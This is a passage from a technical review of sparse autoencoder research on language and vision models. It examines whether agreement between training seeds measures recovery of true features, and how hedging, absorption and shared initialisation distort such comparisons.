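| Too small | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With too many latents, the runs recover the true features well but agree much less. If every pair of latents had c = 0.95 and unrelated errors, the formula would give an agreement of 0.90. Song and colleagues attribute the lower observed agreement to duplicates. Each run learns several good copies of some true features, but different runs duplicate different features.

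Suppose, for example, that there are two true features, A and B, at right angles, and each run has four latents. One run learns three copies of A and one of B, while the other learns one copy of A and three of B. Both runs have recovered both features. One-to-one matching pairs A with A once and B with B once, but the remaining two pairs each match a copy of A with a copy of B, at a similarity of zero, so the agreement is 0.5. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs every latent with an exact copy, so the agreement is 1.

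Taking the 0.77 as an estimate of recovery would therefore underrate a dictionary that has a good copy of nearly every true feature. This kind of duplication probably explains little of the instability on GPT-2, because Gerasimov and colleagues found almost the same matches there with both rules.

The recovery score, GT-MCC, also leaves out half of the 160 latents in the oversized dictionary, because it averages over only as many pairs as the smaller dictionary allows, here 80. Agreement averages over all 160 latents, which is partly why the two scores differ.

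The same rule overstates recovery for the dictionary that is too small. With 80 latents for 800 features, at least 720 features have no latent of their own, but they don't lower the score. A recovery of 0.75 means that the 80 latents have an average cosine of 0.75 with their assigned features, not that the SAE found 75% of the 800 features.

### Agreement that rises without recovery

In a follow-up with 800 features, 80 latents and 20 dimensions, Song and colleagues divided the true features into clusters of equal size. They then trained three seeds for each number of clusters:

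| Clusters | Features per cluster | Recovery | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 0.742 | 0.621 |
| 10 | 80 | 0.747 | 0.634 |
| 50 | 16 | 0.740 | 0.651 |
| 100 | 8 | 0.746 | 0.665 |

Agreement rises at every step, while recovery stays near 0.74. Song and colleagues conclude that grouping the features makes learning more consistent. But ranking these settings by agreement alone would put the last one first, although it recovers the true features no better than the others.

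The last setting may even be the hardest in which to identify individual features. If all the features in an activation come from the same cluster, as in Song and colleagues' other cluster experiments, eight active features out of eight means that the whole cluster always fires together. Any other eight directions that span the same subspace could then rebuild the same activations with eight coefficients. The data would identify the subspace but not the features within it. (Gerasimov and colleagues report a similar result for synthetic features that occupy several dimensions.)

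Chance again accounts for much of these scores. In 20 dimensions, a random direction has an average cosine of about 0.67 with the closest of 800 random features, so a recovery of 0.74 is only modestly better than chance. Two random dictionaries of 80 latents would agree at about 0.5. Much of the gap between recovery and agreement exists before training, because each latent is compared with 800 true features but with only 80 latents in the other run.

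### Common and rare features

Features in language differ greatly in how often they occur. To imitate this, Song and colleagues made ten clusters of 80 features each and set their probabilities by Zipf's law, which roughly describes word frequencies. The cluster of rank i had a probability proportional to 1/i, so the second most common cluster was half as likely as the first. The researchers trained SAEs with only 80 latents for all 800 features.

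The SAEs assigned disproportionately many latents to common clusters. The number of latents per cluster grew roughly as the cluster's probability to the power 1.34. The most common cluster is ten times as likely as the rarest, so by this rule it gets 22 times as many latents, about 36 compared with fewer than two. The SAEs also recovered its features more accurately.

Song and colleagues use this to explain why common features agree more across runs. They say a single SAE can have too few latents for rare clusters but enough, or even too many, for common ones. In this experiment, however, even the most common cluster had only about 36 latents for its 80 features. The SAE had too few latents for every cluster, and the shortage was much worse for the rare ones.

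A larger simulation has 50,000 clusters with about eight features each. Their frequencies fall slowly at first and then very steeply, as word frequencies do. With 1,000 latents, pairs that fired more often were more similar across runs, as Song and colleagues also found on Pythia-160M. This link was weak with 80 or 160 latents and strong with 10,000.

This simulation reproduces the pattern but can't show that the common latents are more accurate, because almost any latent would look like a true feature. It places 400,000 true features in 20 dimensions, so even a random direction has an average cosine similarity above 0.8 with the nearest true feature.

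Measuring agreement also cannot reveal rare features that every run misses, because it compares only the latents that the runs learned. Two runs could both learn only the most common tenth of the features and still agree perfectly. An auditor looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour would then see no failed match to suggest that anything was missing.

### Larger synthetic tests

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) measured how many true features SAEs find in a harder setting, with 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active at a time. Each SAE had the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

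When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. This is better than the theorem guarantees, because the number of active features varied between activations. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. (Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size.) With BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

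In a second version, the most common features fired on about 6% of activations and the rarest on about three in a million. TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other types 7–9%, and almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Every type still explained about 71% of the variance. The 0.97 in Song and colleagues' matched experiment therefore depends on the features being equally common and on the choice of TopK, as well as on having the right number of latents.

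Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) consider most earlier synthetic experiments too small and unrealistic to compare SAE types. Their benchmark, *SynthSAEBench*, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The features fire at different frequencies, some tend to fire together, and some form hierarchies in which a specific feature fires only if a general one does. They recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents because they expect SAEs for language models to have fewer latents than there are true features.

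No type of SAE recovered the features perfectly, even though every activation was a sum of fixed directions, as SAEs assume. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs of five types on the same benchmark and found recovery scores between 0.56 and 0.79. These scores are well above the roughly 0.15 that a random dictionary would get in 768 dimensions, but well below what Song and colleagues found in the matched case.

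Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with five seeds per setting, and for most types of SAE the recovery scores barely differed between seeds. The experiment shows that results can be very steady across seeds while recovery is far from complete. Similar scores also don't establish that the runs learned the same latents.

### Agreement as a stand-in for recovery

Song and colleagues call agreement a "justifiable proxy" for recovery when the true features are unknown, and a practical lower bound on it. In all of their experiments with wrongly sized dictionaries, agreement was indeed lower than recovery. By the formula, two latents with the same accuracy c agree no more than c as long as

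r ≤ c / (1 + c)

This allows r to be as high as 0.47 for latents with c = 0.9, and 0.33 for latents with c = 0.5. Latents with c = 0.5 and r = 0.75 violate the bound, since they agree at 0.81 but their recovery is only 0.5. With synthetic data, a researcher can calculate r and check whether the bound applies. On a language model, the true features and r are both unknown, so using the bound means assuming a limit on how much error the runs share. Correlated features and a wrong choice of k can both make r large.

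The proxy works best in the case for which Song and colleagues proved their theorem, where the data come from a sparse sum, the dictionary has the right number of latents, the sparsity is correct and the features are about equally common. High agreement between TopK runs is then good evidence of recovery, because there is only one dictionary for them to agree on. But researchers who study language models don't know the right number of latents or the correct sparsity, and they have good reason to think that feature frequencies are very uneven.

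Outside that case, a low score is still a useful sign that the dictionary depends on the seed. But Song and colleagues overstate the problem in suggesting that an SAE with low agreement is unlikely to have found the true features. Their own oversized dictionaries scored 0.77 for agreement across seeds and 0.95 for recovery of the true features.

Chanin scored his 35 synthetic SAEs on several popular benchmarks and checked whether the SAEs with higher scores also recovered the true features better. One benchmark, spurious correlation removal, measures whether deleting a few latents makes a classifier stop relying on a misleading cue. With 500 latents deleted, repeated evaluations of a single SAE varied by only about 6%, but higher scores on the synthetic SAEs went with worse recovery (a rank correlation of −0.64). Researchers could test PW-MCC more thoroughly in the same way, by training each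 of the 35 SAEs with several seeds and checking whether the settings whose runs agree more also recover more of the true features.

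## Mistakes that every run repeats

Two runs can agree on an inaccurate latent only if they make much the same error, and the loss can cause that shared error. With some data, a direction that mixes two features has a lower loss than the true feature, so training leads away from the true feature whatever the seed.

### One latent for two features

Suppose that feature A is present in every activation and feature B in half of them. Their directions are at right angles and have length one, so half the activations are (1, 0) and half are (1, 1). An SAE has a single latent with decoder vector u, and for each activation h its encoder finds the best coefficient, h · u. The squared error is then ‖h‖² − (h · u)². The first term doesn't depend on u, so the best u is the one with the largest average (h · u)². This average equals uᵀMu, where

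M = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]]

The diagonal entries of M give how often A and B occur, and the off-diagonal entries give how often they occur together. The best direction is (0.85, 0.53), the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue, and it leaves an average error of 0.19. A latent that points exactly along A leaves an average error of 0.5, because it misses B every time B occurs.

This optimum is unique apart from its sign, so perfectly optimised runs all find the same direction, 32 degrees away from A. In the agreement formula, c is 0.85 and r is 1. A new sample of data would not reveal the error either, because the unique-minimum theorem applies here as it does to K-means.

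The mixture is real in the weakest sense, as the single direction that best summarises the activations, but it is not one of the directions that generated them. The latent fires at 0.85 when A occurs alone and at 1.38 when A and B occur together. Someone reading its examples would probably label it "A", but steering a model with it would also add B.

### Feature hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found the same error in trained SAEs. When an SAE has too few latents to give every feature its own, it mixes correlated features, which they call feature hedging. In their simplest test, they trained an SAE with one latent on two orthogonal features, A and B, in 50 dimensions. When B occurred in a fifth of the activations that contained A, and never without A, the latent's cosine with B was about a quarter of its cosine with A. The eigenvector method predicts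 0.24. They also calculated the loss for a range of mixtures of A and B. It had a single minimum, between the two features, and an L1 penalty did not move it.

B does not have to depend on A completely. An SAE also has a decoder bias, a constant vector that it adds to every reconstruction. If the latent fires exactly when A is present, the bias can account for how often B occurs without A, and the latent then has to account only for the difference that A makes:

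| B's frequency with A | B's frequency without A | Difference | What the trained latent contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | no B |
| 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | some B, at any L1 penalty |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | some B, unless the L1 penalty was high |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | a negative amount of B, at any L1 penalty |

In the last two settings, adding a second latent removed the mixing, and the SAE recovered both features.

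To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, then added 64 latents and trained it on 250 million more. They also continued training a copy without the extra latents. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new latents learned, the old latents' decoder vectors should differ between the two versions along the new latents' directions. On Gemma-2-2B, they differed more along those directions than along 64 random ones. This held for every dictionary size they tested, from 128 to 65,536, and the effect was much larger in small dictionaries.

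Random directions are an easy baseline to beat here too, because both the new latents and any changes to the old ones are likely to lie in the directions where activations vary most. Adding 64 latents is also a far bigger change to a dictionary of 128 than to one of 65,536. The more specific evidence is a single case, in which an added latent fired on links to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that lost the most of that direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use.

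### Too few active latents

An SAE with a latent for every feature can still mix features if too few latents are allowed to fire at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) began with five orthogonal features, each present in 40% of activations, so two were active on average. One feature was positively correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with each other. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of two active latents recovered all five features.

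They then lowered the average to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary, but training moved away from it. The latents for the four other features each gained a positive component of the first feature, but no component of one another. When the correlations were negative, the added component was negative, and without correlations there was no mixing. The errors therefore followed the correlations in the data, which are the same for every seed.

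A larger test used 50 features with random correlations, 11 of them active on average. With only five active latents, every latent was a mixture of features. The learned dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features under the same limit. A researcher who chose the dictionary with the lower reconstruction error would therefore reject the true one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum when too few latents can fire. Their proof covers TopK SAEs that have no biases and share weights between the encoder and decoder. It shows that the loss falls when a latent gains a little of another feature that is present but has no active latent. The helpful addition is always positive in that setting, so the proof doesn't explain the negative components in their experiments, which probably come from the bias, as in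 the table above.

In the example with A and B, suppose the SAE now has two latents, only one of which can fire at a time. The true dictionary leaves an average error of 0.5, because it can rebuild only half of each activation that contains both features. A dictionary with latents along A and A + B rebuilds every activation exactly. By Hillar and Sommer's argument for k = 1, no other pair of latents can do so. Here, their theorem therefore guarantees agreement on a wrong dictionary, whose second latent has a cosine of only 0.71 with B.

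Allowing too many active latents could instead make seeds disagree. If both latents in a TopK SAE can fire, the pair A and B rebuilds the data exactly, and so does the pair A and A + B. The loss is the same for both pairs, so different seeds could end with different ones. In the 50-feature test, an SAE with 18 active latents learned many correct latents alongside some mixtures. The SAE recovered the true features when training started with 20 active latents and gradually reduced them to 11, but many mixtures remained when training started with two and increased them to 11.

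Nobody knows the right number of active latents for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average absolute cosine between different latents in one dictionary. If two otherwise orthogonal latents contain components γ₁ and γ₂ of the same extra feature, their cosine is γ₁γ₂, so widespread mixing raises the average. In the 50-feature test, the average was lowest at the correct number, 11. In the layers they tested of Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average rose sharply when fewer than about 200 latents were active. Classifiers that used only a few latents to detect known concepts also worked best near that number.

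By one estimate, the right number of active latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is about 200–250, whereas most public SAEs have fewer than 100. The estimate is rough because some of the curves are nearly flat over a wide range. Still, the method needs only one seed per setting and can reveal an error that all seeds share.

### Feature absorption

A related error can occur even when both features have their own latents. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that fires on most words starting with S, but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" fires instead. It has absorbed the general feature, and its decoder vector contains a small part of the "starts with S" direction. Removing this latent impaired the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but had no significant effect when the "starts with S" part was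 first taken out of the latent.

To see why this lowers the loss, suppose again that B ("short") occurs only with A ("starts with S"). Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs in which δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

| | Encoder vector | Decoder vector | Fires on A alone | Fires on A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General latent | A − δB | A | 1 | 1 − δ |
| Specific latent | B | B + δA | 0 | 1 |

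Every SAE in this family rebuilds the data perfectly. On activations with both features, the L1 penalty is proportional to 2 − δ, so it is lowest at full absorption (δ = 1). This assumes that the specific latent's decoder vector can grow longer than one, which researchers usually prevent. If its length is fixed at one, the latent must fire at √(1 + δ²), and the penalty is proportional to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1. At δ = 1, the decoder vectors point along A and A + B, the same wrong dictionary as in the two-latent example.

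Training produced this result in a toy SAE with four features. Absorption was only partial when B sometimes occurred without A, or when A varied in strength. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Larger and sparser dictionaries had more of it, so adding latents can reduce hedging but increase absorption.

*HiPACE* (2026) derives a bound that correctly predicted where absorption occurred in a sweep of synthetic settings. If the structure of the data and the SAE's settings determine where absorption happens, it should recur across seeds.

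Comparing decoder vectors can't reveal the gap in the general latent, because its decoder vector is exactly right. An auditor might monitor a deception latent that doesn't fire on one kind of deceptive answer, because that kind has its own latent. Ten new runs could all contain a perfect match for the general latent and all have the same gap. Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule, which also compares encoder vectors, would not help if every encoder had the same gap. It could help if the runs absorbed different specific features. If one run absorbed B and another absorbed C, the general latents' encoders would be A − B and A − C, with a cosine of only 0.5.

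### Whether reruns would reveal the error

These papers don't show how often real runs share their mistakes. *Feature Hedging* uses ten seeds per setting in one experiment, and *Sparse but Wrong* uses three to five in several. Both only average scores across the seeds and don't compare the latents of different runs. The main experiments in *A is for Absorption* don't compare latents across runs either. Most use public SAEs for Gemma 2, apparently from the collection in which every SAE started from the same seed.

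The claim that seeds would agree on these errors is therefore an inference from the optimum being unique. This inference is sound for the small examples with A and B. For larger dictionaries, *Sparse but Wrong* proves only that training should move away from the true features, and different runs might move in different directions.

Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 40 latents on synthetic data with 40 features in eight dimensions and eight features active at a time. They varied k from 2 to 16. Recovery was highest at k = 8 and fell steeply below it and more gradually above it. They write that a badly chosen k also lowers agreement, which would make agreement a useful warning, but they plot only recovery for this experiment.

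The peak at k = 8 is also hard to interpret, because it may partly reflect the number of dimensions in the data instead of the number of active features. The data have eight dimensions, so eight latents are enough to rebuild any activation.

More importantly, they drew the active features at random, so no pair occurred together more often than any other. An SAE with too small a k has to merge features, but these data do little to favour one merger over another, so different seeds can merge different pairs. In language, the feature for "short" always occurs with the feature for "starts with S", which favours the same merger in every run. Song and colleagues also recognise this possibility, warning that high agreement with poor reconstruction may mean that k is too small.

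In a variation on the two-feature example, A alone, B alone and both together are equally common, so no single merger is favoured. The SAE again has two latents, and only one may fire at a time. The latent that fires when both features are present must therefore also fire for A alone or for B alone. If it is shared with A, the best latents are (0.85, 0.53) and (0, 1), and if it is shared with B, they are (1, 0) and (0.53, 0.85). Both dictionaries have the same loss, so even perfectly optimised runs can differ.

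| Data | Latents | Recovery | Agreement between ideal runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| B occurs only with A | one | 0.85 | 1 |
| B occurs only with A | two, one active at a time | 0.85 | 1 |
| A alone, B alone and both, equally often | two, one active at a time | 0.93 | 1 or 0.85 |

Even when the runs in the last row differ, both pairs of latents have a similarity of 0.85 and still count as matches, so only the average similarity falls. More generally, two equally accurate latents with unrelated errors fail to match only if their accuracy c is below 0.84. Counting matches therefore reveals mixtures only if the runs mix in different features and mix in a lot of them. Hedging and absorption depend on the dictionary size and the number of active latents, so changing either is a better test than changing the seed.

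On language models, choosing the sparsity with the highest agreement might make the mixing worse. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Song and colleagues tried k = 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640, and TopK runs agreed most at 80. That is less than half the 200–250 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate for the same layer. TopK runs on Pythia-160M and GPT-2 also agreed more when fewer latents could fire. If k is already too small in these dictionaries, reducing it further could raise agreement while making the latents less accurate.

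The two Gemma results are not directly comparable because the dictionaries differ in size, but this difference makes the gap harder to explain. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect larger dictionaries to need more active latents, and Song and colleagues used the larger dictionaries, with 65,536 latents.

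## Training methods that make runs agree

Several teams have designed training methods to make dictionaries from different seeds agree more. By the formula for synthetic data, 1 − agreement = (1 − c²)(1 − r), such a method can raise agreement either by bringing latents closer to the true features (a higher c) or by making the runs err in the same direction (a higher r). Other evidence is therefore needed to show that the latents have improved.

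### Dictionaries built from k-means centres

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, build every decoder vector out of the data. They first run K-means on the activations, which gives a fixed list of centres C (32,000 in their main experiments). Each decoder vector is a weighted average of these centres plus a small correction:

D = WC + Λ

Each row of D is one decoder vector. The weights in each row of W are non-negative and add up to one, and each row of the correction Λ has a length of at most δ. Training adjusts W and Λ but keeps the centres in C fixed. For example, if two centres are (4, 0) and (0, 2), weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give (3, 0.5). Without the correction, no weights on these two centres could give a vector with a negative entry.

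*Archetypal SAEs* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), a blog post about the method, attributes the instability of ordinary SAEs to directions that drift away from the data and react strongly to small changes in training. Archetypal SAEs tie each direction to real activations, which should prevent this. On DINOv2, an image model from Meta, archetypal runs had an agreement score of 0.927, compared with 0.542 for ordinary TopK runs. Archetypal SAEs explained 89.3% of the variance and TopK SAEs 89.5%, so the method seemed to improve agreement with almost no loss of explained variance.

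### One starting dictionary for every run

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute this agreement to how the runs are initialized. In the code that Fel and colleagues published, W starts as the identity matrix and Λ starts at zero, so each decoder vector starts at a k-means centre. Runs that share their centres therefore have identical dictionaries before training. Their encoders start from different random weights, but these can change the dictionary only through training. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison did not start with identical dictionaries.

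Part of the confusion arises because researchers mean different things by a new seed. According to Brzozowski and Chung, who also checked some of the code, Paulo and Belrose changed the starting weights and kept the order of the data, as did Song and colleagues. Fel and colleagues changed the order of the data, but their archetypal SAEs kept the same starting dictionary.

Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where runs agree at the end of training, from stabilisation, where runs from different starting points grow more alike. Only stabilisation shows that the data made the runs more alike. A dictionary frozen at the same random values in every run would be perfectly stable without learning anything.

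Brzozowski and Chung measured stabilisation by tracking the distance between two runs throughout training, defined as one minus the average cosine between each decoder vector and its nearest neighbour in the other run. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on layer 6 of Pythia-160M for 50 million tokens. Archetypal runs that began at the same centres stayed at a distance of about zero. When each archetypal run instead started with random weights and corrections, the distance fell from 0.88 to about 0.35. Ordinary TopK runs with random starts ended at about 0.17.

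The paper describes the archetypal runs as converging at about half the rate of the TopK runs. The gap looks smaller as a share of the initial distance. The archetypal runs closed about 60% of that distance, and the TopK runs closed about 80% if they began at the chance level of roughly 0.87. Still, the archetypal constraint did not speed up convergence.

However, the random start may have put the archetypal SAEs at a disadvantage. If the random weights are spread over thousands of centres, every average lies close to the mean of the data, which is a poor starting point for a dictionary. A fairer test would rerun K-means with a new seed for each SAE, so that each run starts from different centres but the method otherwise works as Fel and colleagues designed it.

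A second experiment does not depend on that random start. Brzozowski and Chung used Fel and colleagues' public example, which covers DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits, and repeated it on Pythia-160M. Here the distance uses one-to-one matching:

| SAE | Starting dictionary | Distance, DINOv2 | Variance explained, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia | Variance explained, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
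| Ordinary TopK | random | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal | shared centres | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Ordinary TopK | shared centres | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

Ordinary TopK runs started from shared centres agreed with each other far more than the archetypal runs did. Adding the archetypal constraint reduced agreement and made reconstruction worse. Brzozowski and Chung also trained an archetypal SAE with the constraint switched off and got exactly the numbers in the last row. The two versions perform the same computation, so this result is not separate evidence.

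The experiments cover only one class of images and one layer of a small language model, with one group of settings, and they don't reproduce the near-equal reconstruction that Fel and colleagues reported. But they show that a shared start is enough to produce high agreement, and that the original comparison could not separate the effect of the shared start from the effect of the constraint.

Fel and colleagues also reported gains that don't depend on comparing runs. In one test, they made collages of four objects and checked whether some latent could detect each object. Accuracy on DINOv2 rose from 81% with TopK to 94% with the relaxed archetypal SAE. With 9 to 20 possible objects, always answering "absent" would be right 56–80% of the time. In another test, they compared decoder vectors with the directions that an image classifier uses for its classes. For the largest dictionaries on a vision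 transformer, the average cosine similarity between a class direction and its closest decoder vector rose from 0.29 to 0.50. Brzozowski and Chung did not run these tests on ordinary TopK with a k-means start, and they leave open whether the constraint has benefits other than stability.

Convergence from different starts is better evidence than agreement at the end, but it isn't evidence that the learned features are accurate. In the example where feature B occurs only with feature A, an SAE with one latent learns the same mixture of A and B from almost any start, so a plot of the distance between runs would show clear stabilisation.

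### Activations with a large mean

Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin. If all the activations lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, vectors built from them point in similar directions, regardless of how the activations differ from one another. Brzozowski and Chung compare this to a distant galaxy, whose stars all appear in nearly the same part of the sky.

Suppose that each k-means centre is μ + v, where μ is the mean activation and v is what sets that centre apart. If the v parts have equal lengths and are at right angles to μ and to each other, the cosine between two centres is

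‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + ‖v‖²)

When Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean from the activations, the average cosine between centres fell from 0.362 to 0.002 on Pythia-160M and from 0.298 to −0.001 on DINOv2. By the formula, a mean only three-quarters as long as v is enough to produce a cosine of 0.362.

This also makes the usual matching threshold, a cosine of 0.7, easier to pass. If two vectors share a component that contributes 0.362 to their cosine, their remaining parts need a cosine of only 0.53 to reach the threshold, so the angle between those parts can be up to 58 degrees instead of 46. Archetypal SAEs benefit more than ordinary ones because they build their decoder vectors from the centres, while an ordinary SAE can leave the mean to its decoder bias.

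Fel and colleagues write that they standardised each coordinate of the activations, which would remove the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public example or the software library. The dictionary's published stable rank still limits how much the mean could have contributed. Stable rank is the total squared length of the dictionary's vectors divided by the squared length along their most common direction. For vectors of length one, the average cosine between all pairs can't exceed one divided by the stable rank. The archetypal dictionary has a stable rank of 5.9, so its average cosine is at most 0.17. Even if the mean contributed the full 0.17, the remaining parts of the vectors would need a cosine of about 0.91 to reach the reported agreement of 0.927. The mean can therefore explain only a small part of that score, and the shared start is the more serious problem. Brzozowski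 and Chung also say that their main conclusion does not depend on the mean, and they subtracted it in their own experiments.

### Matches across the layers of Gemma 2

A shared seed can also connect SAEs trained on different layers. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) matched latents between layers of Gemma 2. They rescaled each latent by its firing threshold, then paired the latents one to one so that their weights differed as little as possible. A language model compared the written descriptions of matched latents. It judged almost none of the pairs in the first layers to have the same meaning, but the number rose after layer 10.

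All the SAEs they used came from the collection with a single seed, and Paulo and Belrose think the positive results probably depend on this. Similar descriptions of the latents don't rule that out. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so two SAEs with the same starting weights could settle into the same local optimum and learn latents with the same meaning. An SAE with another seed might learn different latents.

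One of Balagansky and colleagues' baselines is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. If latents stayed close to their initial weights, latent 500 in one layer would usually match latent 500 in the next. But pairing latents by number left a large difference between their weights, so the shared seed did not preserve the order of the whole dictionary. Some latents could still have kept their numbers. Counting the matched pairs with the same number would help settle this, because a random pairing would produce only about one such pair, however large the dictionary.

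### Penalising disagreement

Marks and colleagues proposed the most direct method, mutual feature regularisation, in 2024. It trains several SAEs in parallel and adds a penalty that pushes them to learn similar features. Jedryszek and Crook explain that features shared by several runs are more likely to correspond to genuine factors in the input. Paulo and Belrose cite the work as finding that aligning two seeds improved TopK SAEs, so the benefit may extend beyond agreement. Training two SAEs doubles the compute required.

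The penalty was motivated by treating a match as evidence that a latent is real, but it weakens that evidence. In the earlier example with match rates of 90% for real features and 10% for spurious ones, a match multiplied the odds that a latent is real by nine. If the penalty raises these rates to 95% and 80%, a match multiplies the odds by only 1.2. The match rate for spurious latents can rise this much because both runs see the same data, so a latent that lowers the loss in one run will often lower it in the other.

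Agreement can also rise without any gain in accuracy. In the earlier example where A alone, B alone and both together are equally common, two dictionaries tie for the lowest loss, each with a recovery of 0.93. A penalty on disagreement would make both runs choose the same dictionary. Agreement would then always be 1, but recovery would still be 0.93.

Researchers can train SAEs to agree with each other and still test agreement fairly. They could train one group this way, train a second group separately from new seeds, and compare latents only between the groups. Training would not directly reward matches between the groups.

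### Changing how each run learns

Other methods change how each SAE is trained without sharing information between runs. Agreement between seeds is then still a real test of convergence, but the change may also make the same mistakes more likely in every run.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, require the encoder and decoder vectors of every latent to have an inner product of exactly one. If an activation is s times a latent's decoder vector, the encoder then returns s, as it should when the biases are zero. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this, and many latents end up with an inner product near zero. To satisfy the constraint, the method adds a multiple of the decoder vector d to a freely trained vector a:

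w_enc = a + ((1 − a · d) / ‖d‖²) d

Aligned training improved reconstruction on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and left almost no dead latents, compared with about 20% in small ordinary SAEs with an L1 penalty. On Gemma-2-2B, it also made TopK runs more similar to each other throughout training. Some of this added similarity may come from having fewer dead latents, which are unlikely to match across seeds. Scores for spurious correlation removal improved on Pythia-160M but were mixed on Gemma-2-2B. These scores are weak evidence of accuracy, because higher scores on this benchmark were associated with worse recovery in Chanin's synthetic tests.

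The constraint in aligned training does not prevent feature absorption. In the family of SAEs that Chanin and colleagues used to explain absorption, both latents have an inner product of one at every value of δ, so the constraint allows full absorption as readily as no absorption.

The weight penalty that Jedryszek and Crook tested raised the shared fraction of live latents mainly by shrinking the dictionary. They also report that it doubled the success rate of steering, from 6.3% to 13.0%, while the explanations' scores stayed about the same. To steer, they add a latent's decoder vector to the model's activations, and a language model judges whether the text moves towards the latent's described meaning. However, they steered only with latents that had a valid explanation. Without the penalty, all 300 sampled latents had a valid explanation, but with it only 185 of 300 did. If the other 115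 count as failures, the success rate with the penalty is 72 out of 900, or 8.0%, which is not clearly better than 6.3%.

The strongest evidence of improved accuracy comes from Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*. Their method, consistent sparse dictionary learning (ConSDL), replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for each activation x, which searches for the non-negative strengths a that minimise

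½‖x − W_dec a − b_dec‖² + λ‖a‖₁

It then readjusts the strengths of the active latents without the L1 penalty, and updates the dictionary. The idea is that an encoder estimates these strengths inaccurately in a single pass, and the errors distort the dictionary. A further penalty keeps latents that fire together from becoming too similar.

Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL on synthetic data with 3,072 to 12,288 true features in 768 dimensions. It recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings. When the features were equally common, TopK's recovery fell from 0.98 with the fewest features to 0.18 with the most, which is close to chance. Across all methods and settings, agreement between seeds had a correlation of 0.90 with dictionary recovery. This supports Song and colleagues' use of agreement as a proxy for recovery, over a much wider range than their own experiments covered.

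However, the data leave out the most troublesome case, correlated features. Choi and colleagues chose the active features independently, so the runs were unlikely to share errors. If r is close to zero, agreement is roughly c² and must rise and fall with accuracy. Correlated features could still cause absorption, because ConSDL keeps the L1 penalty that rewards it. The penalty on similar latents would not prevent this, since it applies only to latents that fire together, and the general and specific latents never do so after full absorption.

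On two vision models and two language models, ConSDL's decoder vectors had an average agreement of 0.84, which is 17.6% above the average of six other methods but only 1.9% above the best of them. ConSDL improved how consistently latents fire by more, 13.3% over the best alternative. That matters for studying what latents do, because *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* proves that, if the rest of the network is linear, two latents' effects on the output can't be more similar than their firing patterns. Classifiers that used only one or five latents performed about as well with ConSDL as with the other methods, slightly better in some settings and slightly worse in others.

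Choi and colleagues also tried leaving out the penalty on similar latents. On CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, this raised agreement from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 latents (45%) were duplicates, compared with one in the full version. Duplicates seem to have lowered agreement in Song and colleagues' oversized dictionaries, whereas here the version with more duplicates had higher agreement. Choi and colleagues kept the penalty, but anyone tuning the method for agreement alone would have removed it.

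## Random networks and random dictionaries

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any feature that an SAE finds in it must come from the text, the architecture or the SAE's own training. A useful check on features should therefore give different results for random and trained networks. Automatic explanation scores are often similar for both. Gerasimov and colleagues found that seed stability did differ between random and trained networks when they tested it on GPT-2, but this doesn't mean that seed stability can identify the features a network uses.

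### Explanations for a random network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three randomised copies of each. The first copy had the model's weights from before training. In the second, they replaced all the weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The third was like the second but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network. As a control, they also ran the trained model on noise, with a fresh random vector each time a token occurred.

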